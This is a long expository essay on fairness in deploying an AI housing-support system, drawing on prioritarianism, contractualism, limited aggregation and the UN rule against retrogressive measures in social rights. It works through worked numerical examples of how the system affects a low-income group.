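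Governments have published figures for how steeply these weights should fall as income rises. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, gave 1.3 for analysts who want to weight effects by income. In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the guide to analysing the costs and benefits of regulations, let agencies use such weights and suggested 1.4. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025, and the 2003 version, which has no such weights, came back into force.

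The proposed system passes easily at both values. But both are estimates of how quickly an extra pound or dollar becomes less useful as people get richer, so a utilitarian could accept them. A prioritarian who agreed with the estimates would want a higher number, to give extra moral weight to people who are badly off. When the formula is applied directly to income, γ combines these two reasons. An office should state how much of its γ comes from each, because evidence about spending and happiness can correct only the part based on usefulness.

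Income in a single year is also a crude measure of who is badly off. Parfit distinguishes people who are badly off now from people who are badly off over their whole lives. A dental student living on 4,000 euros a year might get a very large weight by the first standard and very little by the second.

### Screening experiments at LinkedIn

LinkedIn used Atkinson's idea to check changes to its website. It tries out most new features on some users and compares them with others who don't have the feature, and the usual report gives only the average effect. Saint-Jacques and colleagues added the *Atkinson index*, which measures how unequally something is distributed:

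index = 1 − (equal equivalent ÷ average)

The "equal equivalent" is the amount that, if everyone had it, would score the same under the weighted formula as the actual distribution. Suppose one user visits nine times a week and another visits once. At γ = 1, the equal equivalent is the square root of 9 × 1, which is 3. The average is 5, so the index is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Someone with this γ would accept losing 40% of all visits if the rest were shared equally.

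Every month, a team calculated the index for all experiments and contacted the engineers behind those with the largest effects in either direction. An increase in inequality led to an investigation but did not automatically block a feature. Over more than a year and thousands of experiments, the team often found that the engineers had not intended the effect. In one case, the company eventually stopped promoting a feature that did no harm on average to the rest of the site but made engagement less equal. Quick notifications about new jobs made engagement more equal, because they helped people with weaker professional networks more. The paper reports these effects multiplied by a random number to keep their real sizes confidential, so only their direction is informative.

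According to the paper, the decision-maker would give up 1% of visits to avoid a rise of 0.01 in the index. This is accurate only when inequality is low. In the example of nine visits versus one, where the index is already 0.4, a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing about 1.7% of visits.

A more serious problem with using the index alone is that it can fall when some people lose and nobody gains. If the first user's visits fell from nine to four and the second user still visited once, the index would drop from 0.4 to 0.2. LinkedIn found that sending fewer notifications to its most active members reduced inequality. The change may not have harmed those members, but the index would have fallen even if it had. The weighted total, which multiplies total visits by one minus the index, avoids this mistake, falling from 6 to 4 in the example.

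### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to choose between principles is to ask people who don't know how each one will affect them. Rawls expected people behind this *veil of ignorance* to protect the worst off, while Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment and expected them to maximise the total. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people.

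Participants harvested trees in a computer game in groups of four, where some positions had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had plenty. Some participants chose between these two principles before learning their own position, and others chose afterwards.

In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely than informed participants to choose help for the disadvantaged. In the two largest studies, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of the informed participants had chosen it, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72% of those behind the veil chose it. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which labeled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words.

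The researchers then moved people to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that choice even though it now meant going without the assistant's help, compared with 30% of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, about 30% kept that choice when it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had first chosen from behind the veil. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for only 6.5%. This counts against the idea that people behind the veil protect the worst off merely because they fear ending up there.

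These results support giving the badly off some priority, but they don't establish what γ the housing office should use. Participants had only two options, and the one that Weidinger and colleagues call "prioritarian" helps the most disadvantaged first, which is closer to maximin than to Parfit's view. The assistant also didn't take trees away from anybody. A study closer to the office's problem would measure how many people in A have to gain before participants accept a loss in C.

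### Levelling down

The main argument for preferring priority to equality is the *levelling-down objection*. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. Parfit's example is a world in which some people can see and others are blind. If a disaster blinded everyone, it would remove an inequality and help nobody, and many people cannot believe this would be good in any way.

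Some egalitarians accept the implication. Larry Temkin thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but adds that equality isn't all that matters, so we shouldn't blind anyone. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) concedes that this position is not absurd and that the objection is not decisive, though he still thinks the objection has considerable force. Prioritarians don't face the objection, because they see no value in closing a gap unless somebody benefits.

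In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued that many methods for making machine learning fair level down in practice. Developers define fairness as equal performance across groups, and it is often easier to make a model worse for the group it serves well than better for the group it serves badly. The housing office could equalise the proposed system's error rates by wrongly refusing 26% of each group. Wrongful refusals would rise from 665 to 2,600 without helping anyone in C, and the weighted sum would fall at every value of γ. Mittelstadt and his co-authors instead want developers to set minimum standards of performance for every group and improve the model for any group that falls short.

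Rules that require equality can also hurt the group they are meant to protect, as when the bank in Liu and colleagues' model had to lend to people who were likely to default. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that this can happen even without defaults, if a regulator misjudges how much people value a loan. Suppose 60% of group X and 40% of group Y get loans, but a loan is worth twice as much to people in Y. Y is then better off on average. A regulator who looks only at approval rates will think Y is disadvantaged and might move both groups to 50%, which leaves X, the group that was actually disadvantaged, even worse off. The paper also proves that, in its model, the equality rule helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator correctly identifies that group.

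In the doctoral thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) worked out the best decisions under various fairness rules and found that in some cases the rules made certain subgroups significantly worse off.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) shows mathematically how a rule requiring equal accuracy could harm both advantaged and disadvantaged patients. In the model, a company builds a tool that helps doctors choose between two treatments, and improving the tool costs the company more for disadvantaged patients. The company and the doctor both earn something each time the doctor uses the tool, but each use also burdens the patient, for example with a fee or unease about AI. If the law requires equal accuracy, the company lowers accuracy for advantaged patients by more than it raises it for disadvantaged ones. Because the tool is now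 somewhat better for disadvantaged patients, doctors use it on more of them, including some for whom the improvement doesn't outweigh the burden.

Suppose the tool costs a patient 15% of the value of the right treatment, and the doctor's payment is worth 10% of that value to the doctor. If development costs fit the paper's conditions, accuracy might be 68% for advantaged patients and 62% for disadvantaged ones, and the rule would change accuracy to 64.4% for both. Doctors would then use the tool on 18.8% of disadvantaged patients instead of 14%, and both groups would be slightly worse off on average.

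However, at 62% accuracy the tool was not worth its cost to any disadvantaged patient. Luan and colleagues' formulas imply that, if doctors face no legal liability, the rule can harm the disadvantaged group only when this is the case. The problem arises because doctors earn money from using a tool that doesn't help these patients, and the equality rule makes it worse. A regulator who found this pattern should change how doctors are paid before giving up on better accuracy for disadvantaged patients.

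### One person or several

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that prioritarianism does not account for the difference between choosing for one person and choosing between people. Suppose, to use figures from Parfit's later article, that Tom is equally likely to be badly off, at level 10, or well off, at level 80. We must choose, before knowing which, whether to raise him from 10 to 20 if he turns out badly off or from 80 to 91 if he turns out well off. The second option is better for Tom, with an expected benefit of 5.5 rather than 5. A prioritarian may still have to choose the first, because benefits at level 10 matter more. This seems odd when nobody else is involved, because Tom can't complain that we passed him over for someone much better off. He could make that complaint if he were certain to be at 10, another person, Ted, were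 certain to be at 80, and we helped Ted.

Parfit's article defends prioritarianism with a case in which one of the two men is badly off and the other well off, but we don't know which. Giving the larger benefit to whoever is well off is better for both *in expectation*. Yet we know that one of them is badly off and would get nothing, and Parfit thinks we should help that person. This shows that we can have good reason to do what is worse in expectation for everyone. The case doesn't remove the oddity when Tom is the only person affected.

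Prioritarians can also reply more modestly that their view is about how good outcomes are and doesn't settle what we ought to do all things considered. We could then agree that it is especially bad if Tom ends up at 10, and still choose what is best for him because we are acting on his behalf. This makes the view easier to defend, but an office that adopted it would need a further principle for deciding what to do once it had judged which outcome is best.

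The result in the housing-support case also depends on how the office treats risk. The table uses the incomes people end up with, including the 4,000 euros of a refused member of C. If the office instead applied the formula to each applicant's *expected* income, every member of C would go from 8,800 to 8,440 euros, and nobody would be counted as having only 4,000. The deployment would then pass at γ = 3 and fail only at γ = 4. Averaging treats each applicant's chance of support as compensation for the risk of refusal, even though the people who are refused do not receive that support.

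## Weighing the complaint of each person who would lose

Under a prioritarian total, enough small gains elsewhere can still outweigh the losses in group C. Some philosophers reject this way of deciding. They think a policy has to be justifiable to each person it affects, and that pointing only to small gains for many others does not justify it to someone who loses a lot.

### One complaint at a time

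T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* gives the best-known version of this idea, called contractualism. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks principles "that no one could reasonably reject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people may object only on their own behalf, so a small complaint does not become stronger because a million others share it. It is also unreasonable to reject a policy if every alternative would burden someone else more. We therefore compare complaints between individuals, one against another, and choose the policy that leaves the strongest complaint as weak as possible.

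Comparing complaints resembles maximin, but it counts how much people stand to lose as well as how badly off they are. When applied to groups, maximin selected version 4 of the housing office's system. Relative to version 2, version 4 lowers the risk for each member of C by one percentage point and raises it for each member of A by 11.5. Comparing complaints therefore rules out version 4, unless a point of risk matters more than eleven times as much to someone in C as to someone in A.

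A ban on adding complaints together causes trouble when the complaints are equally strong. In an example from the philosopher John Taurek, five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide drowns everyone left behind. Each swimmer has the same complaint against being left. None of the five can add the other four deaths to her own complaint, because those deaths don't happen to her. Taurek challenges us to explain why the lifeguard shouldn't toss a coin, which would give everyone an even chance.

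Scanlon replies that numbers can break ties. If there were one swimmer on each rock, the lifeguard could fairly toss a coin to decide whom to save. If there were five on one rock and one on the other, and the lifeguard still tossed a coin, any of the four extra swimmers could object that her presence had made no difference to the lifeguard's decision.

Derek Parfit thought the number of people affected matters even when their complaints differ in strength. Suppose Blue will suffer 100 days of pain and many other people will suffer ten days each. Most of us would spare Blue rather than the others, as contractualism recommends. But suppose everyone, including Blue, faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of them or spare everyone ten days. Blue still has the strongest individual complaint, but Parfit thought it clearly false that we should help only Blue. On this view, we favoured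 Blue in the first case because Blue was much worse off than the others. If that is right, the best argument for group C is that it is poor, which prioritarian weights already take into account.

### Prospects and outcomes

Before anyone applies, a member of C can complain about a higher risk of refusal. Later, a member whom the system has wrongly refused can complain about the lost money. Contractualists disagree about which of these complaints decides whether a policy is permissible. The table shows the first kind of complaint, measured as each person's change in risk multiplied by the 6,000 euros at stake.

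| Group | Change in risk under the AI system | Expected yearly change per person (euros) | Total for the group (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 points | +300 | +2,400,000 |
| B | −3 points | +180 | +270,000 |
| C | +6 points | −360 | −180,000 |

The strongest complaint against deployment, held by each member of C, is worth 360 euros, and the strongest against keeping the caseworkers, held by each member of A, is worth 300. Judged by prospects, the deployment therefore narrowly fails, although the total favours it by 2.49 million euros. It would still fail if A had eight million members. It would pass if C's refusal rate rose only to 24%, because each C member's complaint would then be worth 240 euros. The result is close only when complaints are measured in euros, since with γ = 1, C's complaint is about three times as strong as A's.

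In terms of outcomes, someone in C loses 6,000 euros if the office deploys the system, and someone in A loses 6,000 if it doesn't. These complaints are equal in money, so if the number of people on each side breaks ties, the office should deploy the system. But someone in C who is refused ends up much poorer than someone in A who is refused. If that makes C's complaint stronger, the complaints aren't tied, and the office should keep the caseworkers no matter how many people in A would benefit from the system.

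### The case for judging by prospects

Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends judging by prospects. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) criticises the argument and describes its main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of staying completely healthy and a 0.1% chance of dying.

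If Ann were the only child at risk, we would compare the two vaccines for her alone. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 and the second 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that we chose what was best for them, given what we knew.

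This argument relies on the *ex ante* ("beforehand") *Pareto principle*, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any alternative. The principle does not apply to the housing-support case, because the prospects of C's members get worse. Their position is closer to that of the 1,000 children in another of Frick's examples, whose names we know and whom a vaccine is certain to fail, while it cures 999,000 others. Frick thinks we should choose the paralysing vaccine over that one.

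With a million children, though, the risky vaccine will almost certainly kill some too, about 1,000 on average. Philosophers who judge by outcomes count such a child's complaint in full, even though nobody can yet say which child it will be. Rüger supports them with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, which kills the person inside, or at the other 25, which leaves each person inside slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10.

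If we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Shooting at that box gives each hostage an expected score of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. If we judge by these prospects, we should shoot at the ordinary box and let one person die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Rüger finds it hard to see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do, and thinks the reasoning brings back the adding up of different people's losses that contractualists wanted to avoid.

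Judging by outcomes has the opposite problem, because it can forbid almost everything. Debris from aircraft will sooner or later injure someone on the ground, and that person's complaint is stronger than any traveller's complaint about having to go by train. Every method of deciding on benefits, human or automated, will wrongly refuse somebody. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are in effect forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Scanlon originally judged by outcomes but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

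### Prospects depend on what the office knows

An office that judges by prospects has to decide which information about a person to use. If it treats B and C as one group, it finds that their shared risk falls slightly, so everyone's prospects seem to improve and the ex ante Pareto principle supports deployment. If it examines the 400 self-employed members of A separately, it finds that their risk rises from 10% to 25%. Each of them then has a complaint worth 900 euros, much stronger than C's.

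*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined, and that one way of completing it turns it into a version of utilitarianism. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that only objective risk, meaning real chance in the world rather than our ignorance, should weaken a complaint. This could matter a great deal for AI, because if a model always gives the same answer to the same file, there may be no real chance left once an applicant's file is complete. An eligible person whom the model will refuse resembles the children whom the third vaccine was always going to fail. More may depend on chance when caseworkers make the decision.

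Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject the ex ante Pareto principle in some cases even when everyone's prospects really do improve. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind without treatment. The first medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, scored at 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second leaves one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, scored at 0.65, and each child has an equal chance of either outcome. The second medicine gives each child an expected score of 0.825, so it is the better choice under the principle.

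Suppose we knew that Bill would be the unlucky child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that we should then choose the first medicine, because helping the worse-off child matters more than the slightly higher total. If we knew it would be Adam, we should choose the first medicine for the same reason. So we know that we would choose the first medicine whichever child was unlucky, and it would be irrational to choose the second merely because we don't know which child it will be. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve add that if an equal chance makes an unequal result less unfair, we should count that too, which might favour the second medicine.

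The argument limits the reasons the housing office can give for deploying the system, but does not require the office to refuse it. Suppose the office could not tell which applicants belonged to which group, but knew that 30 more people would end up on 4,000 euros a year. Everyone's risk would appear to fall from 10.8% to 6.65%. With γ = 3, the office would reject the system once it knew who those people were, whoever they were, so it should reject it now. With γ = 2, it would deploy the system whether or not it knew. In both cases, the office should base its decision on the final incomes, not on the apparent improvement in everyone's prospects.

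The choice between prospects and outcomes also affects compensation. Paying each member of C 360 euros would remove their complaint about prospects. If the choice is between deploying with a payment and keeping the caseworkers, even 61 euros each would make that complaint weaker than A's. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, finds this kind of payment callous. In Endörfer's example, people living under a flight path face a one-in-a-million risk of an injury that would take 500,000 dollars to compensate. Giving each of them 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as paying 500,000 dollars to anyone injured, but a man who loses an arm would then have only 50 cents in compensation.

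### Adding up claims of similar size

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a middle position called *limited aggregation*. Many people would let one person die to save a large number from being permanently bedridden, but not to spare others a very minor harm, however many they are. Voorhoeve explains both judgments with a rule that adds up only *relevant* claims. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

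Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a weaker claim counts against a stronger one if the person who has it could permissibly put it first while caring about themselves as much as morality allows, and otherwise doesn't. You may use your own medicine to save yourself from paraplegia even though a stranger will die without it, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. You may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list, 64% gave this pair of answers. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers.

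Limited aggregation offers C little protection in the housing office case. A wrongful refusal costs a member of A 30% of yearly income, which is surely serious enough to count against C's loss of 60%. The office should therefore add up the claims, giving C's more weight, as in the prioritarian calculation.

The rule makes more difference when a deployment gives millions of people a slight convenience and a few people a grave loss. Suppose an AI system answers a national health line. It saves 50 million callers two minutes each, but it misses three emergencies that nurses would have recognised, and three people die 40 years early. The callers save about 190 years in total, and the three people lose 120. If a minute saved counts as much as a minute of life, the system does more good than harm. Limited aggregation forbids it, even with 50 billion callers, because nobody may let a stranger die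 to save themselves two minutes.

Judging by prospects gives the opposite answer. Each caller's risk of dying because of the system is 3 in 50 million, which shortens their expected life by 1.3 minutes. That is less than the two minutes saved, so each caller could reasonably prefer the system for themselves.

This disagreement creates a problem for limited aggregation, which Joe Horton raised by considering repeated risky decisions. If it is permissible to send one caller to the system to save two minutes, it seems permissible to do the same for the next caller. After 50 million such decisions, we would expect three deaths, a result that limited aggregation forbids as a single choice. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that similar conflicts arise without any risk. Wu blames the principles Horton uses to connect a series of choices to its overall result, and argues that they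 conflict with other things we believe. For example, we might be free to decline any one of a hundred small rescues but not all hundred.

The reply is easier to accept for the operator of a health line than for a person making separate choices, because the operator makes one decision about all 50 million callers and can foresee the deaths. But an operator that approved many small updates, each with a tiny risk, would face Horton's problem in practice.

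Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) also presents a dilemma about combining groups. To illustrate its first part, suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as large as the largest claim on the other side. If 1,000 people stand to lose 10 euros each and one person stands to lose 100, the small claims count and the 1,000 people win. Now suppose a person who would lose 1,000 euros joins their side and a person who would lose 990 joins the other. The 10-euro claims no longer count, and the 1,000 people's side loses by 1,000 to 1,090, even though its new member has the larger claim.

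Versions of limited aggregation that avoid this result have a different problem. Two groups can each win when compared separately with a rival group, but lose when the two winners are combined and compared with the two losers combined. An office could then change the answer by approving two systems as a package instead of one at a time. In *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart disputes that this is fatal to the view. An office that used limited aggregation would still need a rule about what counts as one decision, much as it needs one about what counts as one group.

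### Identified and statistical victims

People often care more about saving a known person than about preventing the same harm to someone they can't yet name. Frick partly defends this. In one case, Jones is trapped in a mine and will die unless we pay for a rescue. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has as strong a complaint as someone facing certain death. With 1,000 other miners, the money would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that contractualism may then need a further principle that takes the greater loss of life into account.

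Rüger points out that this argument favours Jones because of the size of the risk, not because we know who Jones is. If knowing who someone is strengthened their complaint by itself, the housing office could weaken the complaints against its system by not checking whom it would refuse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that a decision-maker who could easily find this out should do so, and can't plead ignorance afterwards. Frick also accepts ignorance as an excuse only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably be expected to spend.

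Knowing who the victim is seems to matter once a policy is in force. Frances Kamm describes a city that lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Many people would accept that policy but still require a driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay meant that five patients in the ambulance died. Similarly, an office might be justified in using a method that will wrongly refuse some people, but not in leaving a refusal in place after discovering that it was wrong.

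### Causing a loss or failing to prevent one

Most of these examples are about whom to rescue from a virus, an illness or the tide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve set aside cases in which the decision-maker imposes harm, and Voorhoeve's 2015 article considers only naturally occurring harms. Many people think causing a loss is harder to justify. We may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, but we may not withhold it from one patient so that he dies and his organs can save five others.

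An AI health line that misses an emergency fails to save someone who was already ill, whereas one that recommends a fatal dose causes the death. A self-driving car that injures someone a human driver would have avoided also causes the harm. Limited aggregation might permit some trade-offs involving failures to save that would be wrong if the AI caused the harm.

The distinction gives C only limited help. If the housing office deployed the system, it would be responsible for the additional refusals in C, but it is already responsible for the refusals its caseworkers make in A and B. Anyone who wants to give C's losses more weight on this ground would have to show that starting a harmful practice is worse than continuing one. The argument for giving them more weight would be easier to make against an outside company whose product introduced the new errors, since the company had no part in the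 old ones.

### Consent and opting out

Consent can weaken a complaint, but only if people know what they are agreeing to and have an acceptable alternative. These are ethical conditions, separate from the legal requirement of free, prior and informed consent. An applicant who needs housing support can avoid the AI system only by going without that support, so submitting the form is not consent to a 26% risk of wrongful refusal.

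Scanlon thinks the opportunity to choose can matter even if a person never actively chooses. Suppose a city has to remove hazardous waste and warns everyone to stay indoors. A woman ignores the warnings, climbs over the barriers out of curiosity and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks she has no complaint, because people have reason to want such things to depend on their choices and the city did enough to let her avoid the danger. He denies that she forfeited her claim by choosing badly.

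Critics reply that the choice only made this woman worse off, since she would have stayed away if the city had removed the waste secretly. Contractualists answer that everyone has reason to object when officials hide important information because they don't trust the public with it. The housing office might likewise worry that publishing C's refusal rate would discourage eligible people from applying. By the contractualists' reasoning, that worry would not justify keeping the rate secret.

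The office could let any applicant ask for a caseworker. If half of C's members did so and the rates of wrongful refusal stayed the same, the office would wrongly refuse 115 members of C, compared with 130 using only the system and 100 using only caseworkers. The people who stayed with the system would have a weaker complaint if the office had given them notice of both rates and a caseworker took no longer to decide. But the people least likely to read the notice may also be the ones the system most often wrongly refuses. If the law allows it and the office has enough caseworkers to offer this choice, it could protect them better by giving members of C a caseworker by default and letting them opt in to the AI system.

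## The human rights rule against backward steps

More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that covers the rights to social security, housing, health and education. A public office in one of those states has legal duties to the members of group C, whichever moral view its managers hold. The treaty lets states realise these rights gradually, as their resources allow, and does not expressly ban backward steps. The ban comes from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, whose 18 experts monitor the treaty and publish their interpretations of it as "general comments". Courts and other UN bodies often rely on these comments, although they are not binding in themselves.

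### From one sentence to six matters

The doctrine of non-retrogression began as a single sentence in the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990). The Committee wrote that "any deliberately retrogressive measures" would require the most careful consideration. A state would have to justify them fully by reference to all the rights in the Covenant, while making full use of its available resources. The Committee gave no examples and did not explain who had to prove what.

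The next paragraph of the same comment sets out the minimum core. If "any significant number of individuals" lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education, the Committee presumes that the state is failing in its duties. The state can blame a shortage of money only if it shows that it has made every effort to meet these needs first.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights did not use the doctrine again until 1999 but then included it in nearly every general comment, as the legal scholar Ben Warwick recounts in *Unwinding retrogression* (2019). The fullest version is in paragraph 42 of *General Comment No. 19* (2008), on the right to social security, which opens with a "strong presumption" against retrogressive measures. To rebut the presumption, a state must prove that it considered all the alternatives with the greatest care and that the Covenant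 rights as a whole justify the measure. The Committee then examines six matters.

If the housing office's deployment counts as a retrogressive measure, the Committee would first ask whether the office had a reasonable justification. The office has a fairly good one, because 415 fewer eligible people would lose support, which is a gain in the same right. An office that only wanted to save money would have a weaker case. In the 2013 United Nations report on austerity, the High Commissioner for Human Rights rejects savings or fiscal discipline as a sufficient reason.

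The office must also have examined the alternatives comprehensively. It would fail this requirement if it compared only "the system for everyone" with "caseworkers for everyone", because keeping caseworkers for C would reduce wrongful refusals to 635 without raising C's rate. An office budget too small to run both methods would not be enough to excuse the office, because the Committee considers the resources of the whole state.

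Affected groups must genuinely take part in examining both the measure and the alternatives. Members of C would therefore need to hear about the other options while the office could still choose them, so a feedback form about a finished system would come too late.

The Committee looks for indirect as well as direct discrimination, and its list of prohibited grounds includes property and social status. Poverty is not a protected ground in US federal discrimination law, but C's low income could count as one under the Covenant. A system that had no data on applicants' incomes could still discriminate indirectly if it made more errors about poor people.

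The next heading covers three kinds of damage: a sustained effect on the right, an unreasonable effect on rights already acquired, and the loss of the minimum core. Permanently replacing caseworkers would have a sustained effect. Acquired rights would matter most if the office also used the system to recheck people who already receive support. The Committee requires reasonable grounds, due process and a basis in national law before a state withdraws a benefit, and an unexplained score would hardly meet those conditions.

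The minimum core requires social security to let people afford at least essential health care, basic housing, water and sanitation, food and the most basic education. A refused member of C with 4,000 euros a year might well be unable to afford these. In 1990 the Committee was concerned with a "significant number" of people, but in paragraph 42 it asks whether "an individual or group" has lost access to the minimum.

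The last question is whether anyone at the national level independently reviewed the measure. An internal reviewer like the one OMB requires in US agencies would probably not count.

The Committee does not say how many of these matters a state may fail on. Warwick treats them as factors to weigh, but considers a backward step that is incompatible with a state's core duties a violation in itself. He compares this to strict liability because the usual justifications don't apply. But the Committee lets a state plead that it truly lacks the resources to meet its core duties.

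### The austerity letter of 2012

After the financial crisis, many governments cut social spending. On 16 May 2012 the Committee's chairperson, Ariranga Pillay, wrote to all the states that had joined the Covenant. He conceded that some adjustments are "at times inevitable" and set four requirements for them. Warwick (2016) reprints the letter in *Socio-economic rights during economic crises* and argues that it weakened the doctrine.

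| | General Comment 19 (2008) | Letter (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strong presumption against backward steps | Some adjustments "at times inevitable" |
| Duration | Sustained impact counts against the state | Only for the period of the crisis |
| Alternatives | Comprehensive examination | Any other policy, or doing nothing, would harm these rights more |
| Participation | Genuine participation of affected groups | No requirement |
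| Discrimination | Neither direct nor indirect | None, and no disproportionate effect on disadvantaged groups |
| Minimum core | Loss of it counts against the state | Protection at all times |
| Independent review | Counts in the state's favour | No requirement |

States already had to avoid discrimination and protect the minimum core, so Warwick counts only two requirements as specific to backward steps. The policy must be temporary, and it must be necessary and proportionate. He compares these requirements to the emergency clauses of other human rights treaties, which let governments suspend some rights temporarily. The Committee had previously applied the same rules in good times and bad. He also objects that ending a violation does not justify it, and warns of a "law of averages" in human rights.

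The necessity condition can be read in two ways. Read literally, it requires a state to choose the policy that does least damage to Covenant rights. If the housing office measured damage by the number of wrongful refusals, it would prefer the AI system to the caseworkers, and would prefer keeping caseworkers only for C to either option. Warwick finds a looser reading more plausible, in which a policy must be necessary for the economy and adopted with due regard for rights. He fears that governments could then "buy out" people's rights with economic gains, which are hard to attribute to a single cut.

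The letter would not help the housing office much, because the office's change of method is permanent and does not respond to a crisis. The office would also have trouble meeting the condition about disadvantaged groups, because A and B both gain and only the poorest group loses.

Between the letter and Warwick's 2016 article, the Committee examined 54 states and reminded ten of them of the letter or repeated its wording. In 2016 it applied the letter's criteria to the United Kingdom. According to the text reproduced by Human Rights Tracker (2016), it recommended that the government assess the cumulative impact of its measures since 2010 on disadvantaged groups. A cumulative assessment would matter for a group that several AI systems harm in turn, since each system might do only slight damage on its own.

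The six matters still applied after the letter. The Committee's later statement on government borrowing, *Public debt, austerity measures and the International Covenant* (2016), lists the letter's conditions and then all six matters, which the Committee examines for social security. The Committee also called for human rights impact assessments before a state takes out a loan whose conditions might force it to cut back.

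### Backward in law and backward in fact

A backward step in law is much easier to prove than one in people's actual enjoyment of a right. In Warwick's examples, a government repeals a law that guarantees social housing, or it keeps the law while demand outgrows the supply of homes. Anyone with legal training can detect the repeal by comparing two texts, even before it takes effect. Proving that the shortage is a backward step requires collecting evidence over a long period and showing that the state is responsible. This evidence is expensive, and a government may prefer not to gather it.

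In *Djazia and Bellili v. Spain* (2017), a complaint by a family in Madrid who had lost their home, the Committee did find a backward step in fact. Warwick calls this an easy case, because there was a lot of evidence and the family had applied for social housing without success for twelve years. An applicant wrongly refused by an AI system would seldom have a record like that.

Replacing caseworkers with the AI system would normally be a backward step in practice but not in law. However, the office would weaken a legal guarantee if it abolished a right to an interview when it introduced the system. A rule barring applicants without a fixed address from using the new procedure would have a similar effect.

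Warwick would also widen the legal category to include policies, budgets and programmes that people can assess on paper. The decision to deploy the system would qualify. The office already has a table showing that C's refusal rate is predicted to rise from 20% to 26%, so people could object to the decision before 30 more people lose support.

Software is easier to test than many other reforms before applicants depend on it. The office can run the system on past applications and count its mistakes, as long as somebody has checked who was really eligible. Outsiders can't do this without the office's files. Warwick wants the Committee to accept forecasts and the testimony of affected people more readily, which would help applicants who can't see the test results.

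Another difficulty is that "deliberate" may mean only that the state chose the measure, or that it chose to make things worse. Most scholars prefer the second, stricter reading, but Warwick points out that it would let almost any government escape the rule. Britain adopted austerity on purpose, yet no public evidence shows that ministers intended to lower living standards.

If the housing office only has to choose the system deliberately, it clearly does so. If it has to intend the harm to C, an office that never broke down its results by group could say that it did not know about the harm. This stricter reading would therefore reward offices for not measuring. It also fits badly with the rest of the test, because the Committee counts careful consideration in a state's favour, and a state that has considered a measure carefully has surely acted deliberately.

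Warwick thinks an automated, technical or low-level measure would not count as accidental, because international law attributes the acts of minor officials to the state. A state also keeps its duties when it delegates social security to a local authority or lets a company run the scheme.

### A doctrine the Committee rarely uses

In 2019 Warwick counted nine versions of the doctrine in the Committee's work, and the number had risen to ten by the time of Warwick's *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025). Despite widespread austerity, the Committee mentioned non-retrogression only nine times in its conclusions about individual states in the five years after the financial crisis. The Committee sends each state a list of questions before examining it, and only three of the 207 lists Warwick checked included an explicit question about backward steps.

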